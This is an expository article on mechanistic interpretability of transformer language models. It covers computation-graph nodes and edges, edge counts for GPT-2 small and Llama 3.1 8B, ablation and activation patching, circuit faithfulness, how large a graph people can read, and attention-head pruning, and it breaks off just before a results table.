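# Why neuron-level and head-level graphs of language models are unreadable, and how redundancy lets them be pruned

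## What the nodes and edges of a transformer's computation graph are

A computation graph represents a calculation. Its nodes are values, or the components that produce them, and its edges are the operations that link one node to the next. A language model predicts how a text continues, and each prediction is one long calculation, mostly multiplications and sums, that can be drawn as a computation graph. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, draw these graphs to trace an output back to the parts of the model that produced it. The complete graph is far too large to read, but many of its components can be removed with little change in the output, and attempts to make the graph readable rely heavily on this redundancy.

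The graph's size and what it can explain depend on the choice of nodes. The architecture determines the options, and almost all current language models are transformers.

### From tokens to logits

A forward pass is a single run of the model, from input text to prediction. It begins with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A lookup table gives each token a vector, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Most recent models encode position later, inside the attention calculation, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026).

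The resulting vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. A stack of layers then updates it, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron), and each block adds its output to the stream. With LN for layer norm, a rescaling step, one layer computes:

x′ = x + Attention(LN(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(LN(x′))

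These two lines add to x without overwriting it, so at any depth the residual stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier blocks have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this property. Most of the graphs in this literature also depend on it, because it lets researchers separate the sum into terms and examine what each one contributed.

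The attention block moves information between token positions. Its attention heads run in parallel (12 per layer in GPT-2 small), each with its own query, key, value and output matrices. At the current position, the head multiplies the normalised residual vector by the query matrix to get a query. It computes a key and a value in the same way at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score for each position, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then sums the values using these weights, and the output matrix maps the sum back to the size of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the query and key matrices determine which positions the information comes from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what gets copied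 and in what form it arrives.

Textbooks usually describe attention as joining the outputs of all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own block of the matrix and summing the products. Each head therefore adds separately to the residual stream and can be its own node in the graph.

The MLP block works on each position separately. A first matrix expands the normalised vector into a hidden vector, typically four times as long. A nonlinear function then acts on every entry, and a second matrix (the down projection) shrinks the result back. An MLP neuron is one entry of the hidden vector after the nonlinearity and before the down projection. The block's output is again a sum, to which each neuron contributes its activation, a single number, times its own fixed vector. Many recent models use a gated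 version, in which a further matrix supplies a second factor for each hidden entry, but there is still one number per neuron.

Layer norm makes it harder to separate the components' contributions. Before each block, it subtracts the average of the vector's entries, rescales the vector to a standard size, and applies learned weights and offsets. Elhage and colleagues show that every step except the rescaling is fixed and can be folded into the next matrix. The rescaling factor depends on the entire stream, so the components' contributions are strictly separate only while that factor stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues leave layer norm out of their equations, a common simplification.

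After the last layer, the model applies a final layer norm and an output matrix to produce one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Three drawings of the same pass

General-purpose network viewers such as Netron, which Lutz Roeder released in 2017, draw the forward pass at the scale of whole matrices. Each edge is an array that passes from one operation to the next. These drawings are useful for checking the order of operations and where the skip connections run. They contain no values from any particular prompt, so they look the same whatever text the model is processing. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, object that the drawings are huge and barely readable, yet still leave out what passes between the matrices. They are also too coarse for tracing an answer, since all the heads of a layer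 are drawn inside the same few boxes.

At the next finer level, the nodes are the input, the output, and every attention head and MLP block. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) works mostly at this level, as do many of the studies it builds on. A head in layer 9 takes its input from the residual stream, which is the sum of the token vector and every earlier output, so we can expand the sum and draw an edge to that head from every head and MLP block in layers 1 to 8. The running program has no separate step for most of these edges because it only keeps a running total, but they are valid because expanding the sum doesn't change the result.

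*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes three equivalent ways to unroll a transformer into a graph. In the residual form, components connect only through the residual stream. The factorised form has a separate edge between each component and every earlier one. The tree-like form represents each complete path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. The choice of form determines whether a researcher can cut a component, a single connection or a whole path.

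Researchers often refine the head-level graph. An earlier head can affect a later one by changing where it takes information from or by changing what it copies, and a single edge between the two would not distinguish these effects. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits each head into query, key, value and output nodes, following Conmy and colleagues. Other researchers give each head a separate node at every token position. Graphs at this level still don't show the inside of an MLP block, because they represent its thousands of neurons as one node.

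The finest of the three drawings has single neurons and vectors as nodes. Katz and Belinkov build theirs by walking through one forward pass. In the attention block they create nodes for the incoming vector, its normalised version, each head's query, every key and value the head draws on, each head's weighted sum, and the block's output. In the MLP block every neuron gets a node, and so does the total that goes back into the stream. The edges are of two types. Some stand for multiplication and carry the coefficient, which is an attention score or a neuron's activation; others stand for addition and carry the size of the vector that goes into the sum. (Katz and Belinkov use "neuron" for any row or column of a weight matrix, so one MLP neuron in the sense used here appears in their graph as two linked nodes.)

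This graph shows which neurons were active on the prompt and what each one added, which neither of the coarser graphs can show. But its values come from a single prompt, so a reader can't distinguish a neuron that is active on every prompt from one that is active only on this one. An edge labeled with an attention score of 0.6 also doesn't show how that score was computed, although it depended on every other key in the softmax. Even for GPT-2 small, the graph has many thousands of nodes.

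### Why neurons are natural units, and how to label a vector

The entries of some vectors (lists of numbers) in a transformer make better nodes than the entries of others. Neurons make good nodes because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, so the result depends on which axes are used, and the neurons are the axes the model uses. For example, suppose two neurons have the values 1 and −1 before a nonlinearity that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is (1, 0). If we instead rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the same vector reads (√2, 0), then apply the nonlinearity and rotate back, the result is (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. In a transformer, they find one only in the tokens, the attention weights and the MLP activations.

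The output of an MLP block has no such axes. It goes straight into the residual stream, and rotating the stream, along with every matrix that takes input from it or adds to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so each entry of an MLP output corresponds to an arbitrary direction.

The choice of coordinates can greatly change how many nodes a graph needs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the components that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They needed about a hundred times fewer nodes when they used MLP neurons than when they used the entries of MLP outputs. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference. Earlier comparisons had counted output entries as "neurons", which made neuron graphs look worse than they are. Neurons can still be hard to interpret, because many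 are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

The logit lens labels vectors that are in the residual stream or about to be added to it. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020. It applies the model's final layer norm and output matrix to a vector from the middle of the model, as if the model ended there, and shows which vocabulary tokens score highest. Katz and Belinkov applied the lens to the stream before and after one attention block in GPT-2, using the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". The probability of "Tokyo" rose from below 1% before the block to 25% after it. In their tests, a head's values matched the model's output vocabulary only after multiplication by the head's output matrix, and queries and keys showed almost no match with the vectors around them. Even when "Tokyo" is the top token for a vector, the lens does not establish that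 later layers use that vector.

### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its value with another, and then run the rest of the forward pass to see how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average value over a set of inputs, or its value on another input.

Zero is the simplest replacement value and the most disputed. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) argues that zero is arbitrary, because later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset, and reports that zero ablation gave noisy results. The paper studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and replaces values with averages over sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names. The average keeps what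 the sentences share, such as the fact that a name belongs in this slot, and removes the names themselves, which vary. Yu and colleagues take the opposite view, that this leftover information is a problem and only zero fully removes a component. Zero ablation tests whether the model can do the task without the component at all, while mean ablation removes only what the component contributes on this particular prompt.

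*The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that averaging the values is also different from averaging the effects. Suppose a component's value is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, and a later step uses only its magnitude. Replacing the value with its mean gives the later step a magnitude of 0, which never occurs on actual inputs. Replacing it with values from other inputs, one at a time, always gives a magnitude of 1.

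Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a run on a deliberately contrasting prompt. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one MLP block's output with the saved one. If the logit for "Rome" falls and the logit for "Paris" rises, that block carries information about the landmark. The experimenter then repeats the test for every other block. The choice of contrasting prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it would instead pick out the components that track the language.

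The direction of patching also matters. Putting contrasting values into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting normal values into a contrasting run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give very different results. If an output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but corrupting only one has no visible effect.

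Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts, so it can miss a component that is essential to the task but has the same value on both. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that patching made good scores easier to reach in early experiments but led to unsatisfying circuits, and that mean ablation captured much more of the mechanism.

### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

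A circuit is a subgraph proposed to explain the model's behaviour on a given task or prompt. Researchers run a circuit on its own by ablating everything outside it. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task has 26 attention heads. They scored it by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averages 3.56 in the full model. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, keeping 87% of the score.

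That percentage takes zero as the floor, but a model with every component ablated may still score above or below zero. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, correct for this, and their version of faithfulness is the one to keep in mind:

faithfulness = (circuit score − all-ablated score) / (full-model score − all-ablated score)

If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model scores 0 and the circuit scores 3.2, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. Four fifths of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

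A circuit's faithfulness score is not a proportion, because it can exceed 1. Some components push against the right answer, such as the heads Wang and colleagues found that lower the logit of the correct name. A circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit, which is so far above 1 that the circuit is a poor match for the model. The score also depends on the ablation used, and Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes in method shift it considerably.

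Not everyone uses this formula. Conmy and colleagues measure how far the circuit's probabilities over the whole vocabulary diverge from the model's, so a perfect score is 0. Yu and colleagues think this penalises a circuit for differences that have nothing to do with the task, and prefer task accuracy. The terminology is still unsettled. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls the divergence "faithfulness" and reports accuracy separately as "sufficiency".

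A faithful circuit can still leave out components that the model uses. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical chains of components, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only one chain is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete because a complete circuit includes everything that contributes. Their test for completeness is to ablate some subset of the circuit's components in both the circuit and the full model, and check that the two still score alike. This should hold for every possible subset. The one-chain circuit fails when its whole chain is ablated, because the circuit is then empty while the full model still answers correctly using the other chain.

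The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so researchers can only sample them, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that too small a sample makes the result unreliable. The usual substitute is to ablate the whole circuit and score the rest of the model. Arora and colleagues use that score in the faithfulness formula instead of the circuit's score, so the ideal value is 0, and a high "completeness" means an incomplete circuit. This is Wang and colleagues' test with a single subset, the entire circuit. It detects a second chain that runs in parallel from start to finish, but it can miss a component that duplicates only one step, because ablating the whole circuit also removes the earlier steps the duplicate depends on.

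## How many nodes and edges the full graph has

The size of the full graph can be calculated from the architecture without running the model. The usual example is GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 MLP neurons.

### Heads and MLP blocks

The head-level graph has 158 nodes: 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts the edges after expanding the residual stream's sum into its separate terms.

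A head in layer 1 has only the input to draw on. A head in layer 2 can also draw on the 12 heads and the MLP block of layer 1, which makes 14 sources. Each further layer adds 13 more, up to 144 for a head in layer 12. There are 12 heads per layer, and each takes in every source three times, for its query, its key and its value. An MLP block also receives the outputs of the heads in its own layer, so the block in layer 1 has 13 sources and the block in layer 12 has 156. The output draws on everything before it. In total:

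edges into heads: 12 × 3 × (1 + 14 + 27 + … + 144) = 31,320

edges into MLP blocks: 13 + 26 + 39 + … + 156 = 1,014

edges into the output: 1 + 144 + 12 = 157

The sum is 32,491 edges. About 96% of them lead into heads, largely because each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. If one edge stood for all three inputs, the total would be 11,611.

Other conventions give slightly different totals for the same model. Conmy and colleagues' separate query, key and value nodes add three edges per head, or 432 in all. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* argues that these edges are only placeholders, since cutting one amounts to ablating the whole head. The total also depends on the architecture. The Pythia models, a family of open models often used in this research, run the attention and MLP blocks of each layer in parallel, so a head can't feed the MLP block in its own layer.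 A Pythia model with the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small therefore has 144 fewer edges.

### Neurons

GPT-2 small has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 MLP neurons at each token position. A neuron in one layer can feed a neuron in any later layer directly through the residual stream. With *a* for the earlier neuron's activation, *w* for its output vector, *r* for the later neuron's input weights and *s* for the layer-norm rescaling factor, the earlier neuron's contribution to the later one's input is

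a (w · r) / s

Neurons in the same layer can't feed each other, so two connected neurons must be in different layers. Twelve layers give 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs of layers, and each pair of layers gives 3,072 × 3,072, or about 9.4 million, pairs of neurons. The total is 622,854,144 possible edges between neurons. Looking at each one for a second would take almost 20 years. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gets the same figure when counting every possible connection in the model (this is a different Wang from the one who led the Mary-and-John study). Connections between heads and neurons add only about 10 million.

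These are single steps, whereas Miller and colleagues' tree-like form draws each complete path separately, which makes it far larger. A path that passes through no heads and at most one neuron per layer has 3,073 options at each of the 12 layers (one of 3,072 neurons, or none), which gives about 7 × 10⁴¹ paths.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. The same arithmetic gives it 458,752 neurons per token position, 496 pairs of layers and about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. Its MLP blocks are gated, so each neuron takes two inputs from the stream, and drawing them separately would double the number of edges. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks, so most of the neurons counted this way don't run on a given token.

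Most of these edges are weak. Wang measured the cosine of the angle between each neuron's output vector and each later neuron's input weights, which is 1 or −1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2 small, 140,927 pairs have a cosine of at least 0.2 in absolute value. Random vectors would produce about 14 such pairs, so training did connect some neurons, but these pairs are only 0.02% of the total. Only 2,066 pairs reach 0.5, and in Pythia-6.9B only 1,837 out of 133 billion do. On ordinary text, the activations of GPT-2's strongly aligned pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

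The cosine alone doesn't justify deleting all the other edges, because it is computed only from the weights. An edge's contribution on a prompt also depends on the activation *a*, so a poorly aligned neuron that is very active can contribute more than a well-aligned one that is nearly inactive. Thousands of small contributions can also add up to a large one.

### Keeping or removing the sums

The neuron-level graph has hundreds of millions of edges only if we remove the sums. Suppose 3,072 neurons in one layer add their outputs to the residual stream and 3,072 neurons in the next layer take their input from it. If the sum is a node, each neuron needs one edge to it, for a total of 6,144. If we remove the sum and connect every neuron in the first layer directly to every neuron in the next, we need 9.4 million. Across the whole model, removing the sums increases the number of edges from about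 74,000 (one into and one out of each neuron) to 623 million.

The number of edges grows in proportion to the number of neurons if the graph keeps the sums, and roughly with the square of the number of neurons if it doesn't. Llama 3.1 8B has about 12 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small and about 164 times as many neuron pairs.

The smaller graph doesn't show whether one neuron helped activate another, which is what most researchers want to know. If a neuron in layer 3 and a neuron in layer 9 are both highly active, the graph shows only that the first added to the stream and the second took its input from it, as thousands of other neurons did. Katz and Belinkov keep the sums as nodes, so their graphs have this limitation, and they judge that even this smaller graph would be unreadable if it included every neuron and operation.

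The edges of the neuron-level graph are not independent pieces of information. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, a fifth of the number of neuron pairs, and it doesn't store a weight for each pair. The 9.4 million edges between two layers all come from dot products of vectors with 768 entries, the width of the model's residual stream.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that the growth in edges makes searching over them intractable at fine scales, which is why edge-based methods have mostly stayed with whole heads and MLP blocks. Their method searches over nodes instead. This makes it feasible to find neuron-level circuits, but the method doesn't select the connections between the neurons it keeps.

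### Token positions

These counts are for a single token position. The model repeats the calculation at every position in the prompt, so a 100-token prompt has about 3.7 million neuron values and 100 copies of each head-level edge, or about 3.2 million in total.

Attention adds edges between positions. Each head connects a position to itself and to every earlier one, so a 100-token prompt gives each head 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 pairs of positions. Across 144 heads, that makes 727,200 attention edges. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, draw three edges for every pair, one each for the query, key and value, which would bring the total to about 2.2 million. The number of edges grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 1,024 tokens, the longest input GPT-2 accepts, the heads have about 76 million pairs in total.

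| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,024 |
| Head-level edges, one position | 32,491 | 1,592,881 |
| MLP neurons, one position | 36,864 | 458,752 |
| Direct neuron pairs, one position | 623 million | 102 billion |
| Attention edges, 100 tokens | 727,200 | 5,171,200 |

(The head-level figure for Llama gives every head its own key and value inputs. In the actual model, groups of four heads share them, and drawing the shared inputs only once would roughly halve the total.)

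Many automatic methods avoid this growth by merging all positions, so that an edge is in the circuit at every position or at none. Haklay and colleagues found that merging distorts the results, because an edge can push towards the right answer at one position and away from it at another, and the two effects cancel when added. They ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task twice, once letting such effects cancel and once adding their absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17% between the two rankings, while rankings made the same way from different samples of the data differed by about 4%. Merging can also rank an edge with small effects at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position.

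### How large a graph people can follow

Data visualisation researchers have tested how well people read graphs of different sizes, mostly by comparing two kinds of drawing. A node-link diagram shows nodes as dots and edges as lines between them. An adjacency matrix is a grid with a row and a column for each node and a filled cell for each edge.

*A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) tested node-link diagrams and matrices on random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes. The seven tasks were estimating the number of nodes and the number of edges, and finding the most connected node, a node by name, an edge between two nodes, a common neighbour and a path (Fekete, 2014, *Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs*). Above 20 nodes, people did better with the matrix on most tasks. The exception was finding a path,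 for which node-link diagrams were better at every size.

A larger experiment had partly different results. Ren, Marusich and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Node-Link and Matrix Visualizations of Networks*, showed 600 people online a social network of either 20 or 50 nodes. People were faster and more accurate with node-link diagrams than with matrices, but the advantage shrank in the larger network. Density may explain part of the difference between the studies, since the 50-node network had only 71 edges, while the densest graph in the 2004 experiment had 3,600 edges on 100 nodes. People using matrices also improved steadily with practice.

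Path finding is the most important task in reading a computation graph, because tracing an output back to its causes means following edges from node to node. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people with a background in computer science 42 node-link diagrams of 25 to 175 nodes. They asked them to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and count the nodes along it. People were wrong or unsure more than half the time from 100 nodes upwards with two edges per node, from 75 nodes with four, and from 50 nodes with six. At those thresholds, the graphs had only 200 or 300 edges. With six edges per node and at least 75 nodes, accuracy was no better than guessing. Pupil size and most of the measures of brain activity rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell, probably because people had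 given up.

Few experiments have tested larger drawings. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 152 experiments, three quarters of which used graphs of at most 100 nodes and 200 edges. Most of the rest let people explore a small part of the graph at a time. *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations* (Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues, 2022) used networks of 500 nodes, with 150 participants, but only for overview tasks such as spotting clusters and judging density. The more detailed tasks used networks of 50 and 20 nodes. In that study, matrices were the most reliable across tasks.

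The head-level graph of GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, which is within the range these experiments covered, but it has too many edges. It has about 206 edges per node, or 73 if we merge the query, key and value inputs, and path finding was already failing at six. A 158-by-158 matrix would fit on a screen, but matrices are worst at path finding, which is the task that matters here.

These limits apply to static drawings that people looked at briefly. A researcher may spend days on one graph, using an interactive tool that highlights a node's neighbours. A transformer's layers also give the graph an order that the test graphs lacked. These advantages should help, but probably not enough. The head-level graph has about 100 times as many edges as people could follow in the 2020 experiment, and the neuron-level graph has about two million times as many.

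### Why a small graph can still be hard to read

Unlike the participants in these experiments, someone reading a model's graph needs to know what the nodes mean, so even a ten-node graph is no use if nobody can say what its nodes represent. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out that researchers can already read every parameter of a model and record every activation, but that these numbers don't amount to an explanation.

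Polysemantic neurons are one reason the graph is unreadable. Suppose a neuron is active on both legal citations and French recipes, and the graph shows a strong edge from it to a later neuron. The edge depends on the same output vector *w* in both cases, so a reader who sees it on a prompt about soup might be wrong to conclude that it carries information about recipes. Training may have produced the connection because it helps with citations, in which case other neurons have to cancel out its side effect on recipes. The later neuron may also be polysemantic, which makes the edge ambiguous at both ends. Haider and colleagues note that heads, too, often mix several unrelated functions.

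The main proposed explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a model represents more features (properties of the text) than it has neurons, by assigning each feature to a combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. For example, four neurons could represent four features if each stood for one. If each feature instead activates two neurons, there are six possible pairs, so the same four neurons can represent six features. Each neuron then belongs to three pairs, so it is active for three features, which may be unrelated.

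This works only if few features are present at the same time. When one feature is present, the two active neurons identify it. When the feature for neurons 1 and 2 and the feature for neurons 3 and 4 are present together, all four neurons are active, just as they would be for the features for 1 and 3 and for 2 and 4. Most properties of text are rare and seldom occur together (few passages are both legal citations and French recipes), so a model could represent many more features this way and only occasionally confuse them.

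The residual stream has even more room for overlap, because directions in a space with many dimensions can be nearly perpendicular. A stream with 768 entries has at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but Wang notes that the number of nearly perpendicular ones is exponentially larger. Random directions are usually nearly perpendicular: by Wang's chance figures, only about 14 of 623 million random pairs in GPT-2 small's stream would have a cosine as large as 0.2. Features stored along nearly perpendicular directions would interfere with each other only slightly.

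Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, but finding them doesn't prove superposition. A model with as many neurons as features could still spread each feature over several neurons, and its neurons would look just as mixed. In either case, pruning the graph doesn't make the remaining neurons easier to label. Some researchers therefore replace neurons with learned features, which are the units of an auxiliary network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active parts that are easier to interpret. These units usually outnumber the neurons, so the full graph becomes larger and depends even more on pruning.

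## Attention heads that can be removed

Pruning a graph is safe only if the deleted nodes contributed little. In 2019, two groups deleted attention heads from trained transformers and found that many of them made no measurable difference.

Both groups worked on translation models, in which an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder produces the translation. These models have attention within the encoder, within the decoder, and from the decoder to the encoder. GPT-style models have only attention within the decoder, so the early figures don't transfer to them directly.

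### The 2019 experiments

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested a large English-to-French model with 16 heads per layer. They removed one head at a time by setting its output to zero, and measured the effect on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The full model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the encoder's 96 heads changed the score significantly when removed, and removing 4 of those raised it.

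They then removed every head in a layer except the best one. This had little effect in most layers, but in the last layer of decoder-to-encoder attention it lowered the score by 13.6 points. They repeated the test on BERT, a 2018 Google model with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's accuracy never fell by as much as one percentage point, whichever layer they reduced to one head.

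More than 90% of the translation model's encoder heads could be removed one at a time, but a much smaller share of the model's heads could be removed together across all layers. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by importance and removed the least important first, 10% at a time. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads, and BERT 40%, with no noticeable drop in performance. After that, both deteriorated sharply. On three other language tasks, BERT could lose 50% to 60% of its heads.

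Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads. Their English-to-Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU when they kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, they kept 4 heads and lost 0.25 BLEU. But they continued training the encoder while they pruned it, so the remaining heads could adapt. Heads that had attended to the neighbouring word began to track grammatical relations as well. Their results therefore show how many heads a model needs after further training, whereas Michel and colleagues tested how many could be removed without it.

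The heads that remained after pruning were also the easiest to describe. Before pruning, Voita and colleagues had identified heads that attend to an adjacent word, heads that link grammatically related words (such as a verb and its subject), and one head that attends to the rarest words in the sentence. When only 17 encoder heads remained, they still covered all of these roles.

The extra heads may help during training even if the finished model can do without them. When Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention from 144 heads to 26, the score fell from 29.6 to 28.9. A model they trained from scratch with the same 26 heads reached only 28.4.

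Later summaries sometimes misstate these results. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) write that Michel and colleagues showed 70–90% of BERT's heads are removable, but the highest figure in the original paper is 60%, for sentiment classification. They also write that Voita and colleagues removed 79% of the model, but that figure is the share of the encoder's heads removed.

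### How researchers rank heads

BERT's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, so nobody can test them all. Researchers rank the heads instead.

The most direct way to rank heads is to remove each one in turn and measure how much performance drops. This takes one evaluation per head, and it can miss duplicates. When either of two heads is enough, both rank as unimportant, and a researcher who trusts the ranking will delete both even though the model needs one of them.

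A gradient gives a cheaper estimate. Imagine multiplying a head's output by a number that is normally 1 and becomes 0 when the head is deleted. The derivative of the model's loss with respect to that number shows how sensitive the loss is to the head. By the chain rule, the derivative equals the dot product of the head's output with the gradient of the loss at that output, which gives the importance score that Michel and colleagues used:

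importance of head h = average over inputs of | output of h · ∂loss/∂(output of h) |

Scoring every head takes only one forward pass and one backward pass per input. The absolute value keeps a head's opposite effects on different inputs from cancelling out. The score is only an approximation, since it extrapolates the loss in a straight line from its slope at 1 to 0. Even so, Michel and colleagues could prune further with it than with the direct measurements.

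Voita and colleagues had the model learn which heads to drop. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. A count of open gates jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore made each gate random, with a learnable probability of being exactly 0, and penalised the expected number of gates that were not 0. By the end of training, almost every gate was either always open or always closed. Because the gates train together, this method can keep one head of a duplicate pair and drop the other, but it changes the model in the process. (Katz and Belinkov's VISIT ranks heads more simply, by the size of their output.)

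### A model with 4,608 heads

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment on OPT-66B, a GPT-style model from Meta with 66 billion parameters and 64 layers of 72 heads each. They judged it infeasible to remove so many heads one at a time, so they used the gradient score. They then set heads to zero, 10% at a time and without retraining, and tested the model on 14 tasks that included science questions, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension.

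Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads had been removed. Far fewer of the MLP blocks could be removed, about 20% when the prompt had no worked examples and 10% when it did. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the MLP blocks together lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on prompts without examples.

The 70% figure comes from a separate ranking for each task, so the heads that can be removed may differ between tasks. To see how far the rankings overlap, Bansal and colleagues pruned the model for two commonsense tasks using the ranking from a reading-comprehension task. Accuracy was almost unaffected when up to 50% of heads were removed, but had fallen sharply by 70%. At least on these tasks, about half the heads could be removed whichever ranking was used, while whether the next fifth could be removed depended on the task. A graph of one behaviour can therefore omit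 heads that a graph of the whole model would need.

Accuracy is also a lenient measure. In a multiple-choice test, the right answer only has to score higher than a few alternatives, so the model's probabilities can shift a good deal before its choice changes. Accuracy even rose on two of the 14 tasks after 70% of the heads were removed. On another, the full model already did poorly, so there was little room to detect damage.

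### Why performance holds and then falls

The score stays flat at first partly because the procedure removes the least important heads first. But it stays flat for long only if many heads are unimportant, which happens only as training proceeds. Michel and colleagues pruned a small German-to-English model at different stages of its training. After one or two passes through the data, the score fell in a straight line as they removed heads, which suggests that the heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the score.

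The later fall is steep partly because the remaining heads are the important ones. The ranking also becomes less accurate as pruning goes on, because Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads only once, with all of them in place. A head therefore kept its low rank even after its duplicate had been removed. Some heads are backup components, which contribute more once another head has been removed.

Two theoretical papers describe more precisely what limits pruning. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified attention model in which the data contain a known number of hidden features. With H heads and F features, about H − F heads could be removed without significant loss, leaving one head per feature. Removing more would leave a feature without a head and reduce performance. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that performance in the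 task it analyses depends mainly on the total size of the keys across all heads, so pruning should be safe as long as enough of that total remains. Neither result gives a way to calculate the threshold for a real language model, where nobody knows the number of features.

### Attention sinks

Many removable heads in current models put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

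The usual explanation starts with the softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to add up to one. If a head links verbs to their subjects and the current token is a comma, there is no subject to attend to, but the weights must still add up to one. Many models begin every text with the same special marker, and the head can put most of its weight there. In a GPT-style model, the first position can attend only to itself, so the vector there is the same for every prompt. A head with 95% of its weight on the marker therefore adds nearly the same vector whatever the text is, and only the other 5% of its attention can carry information about the prompt.

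Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, turned this pattern into a pruning rule. Their sink score for a head is the average attention that all T positions in a text pay to the first one:

sink score = (1/T) × sum over positions t of (attention from t to the first token)

They computed the score on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, then removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a high-scoring head rarely changed MMLU accuracy. Removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects and sometimes reduced accuracy. A high score is therefore good evidence that a head is dispensable, but a low score doesn't show that it is important.

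Next, they removed the highest-scoring 12.5% of heads at once, without retraining, and left the first and last layers intact. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent before and after the removal.

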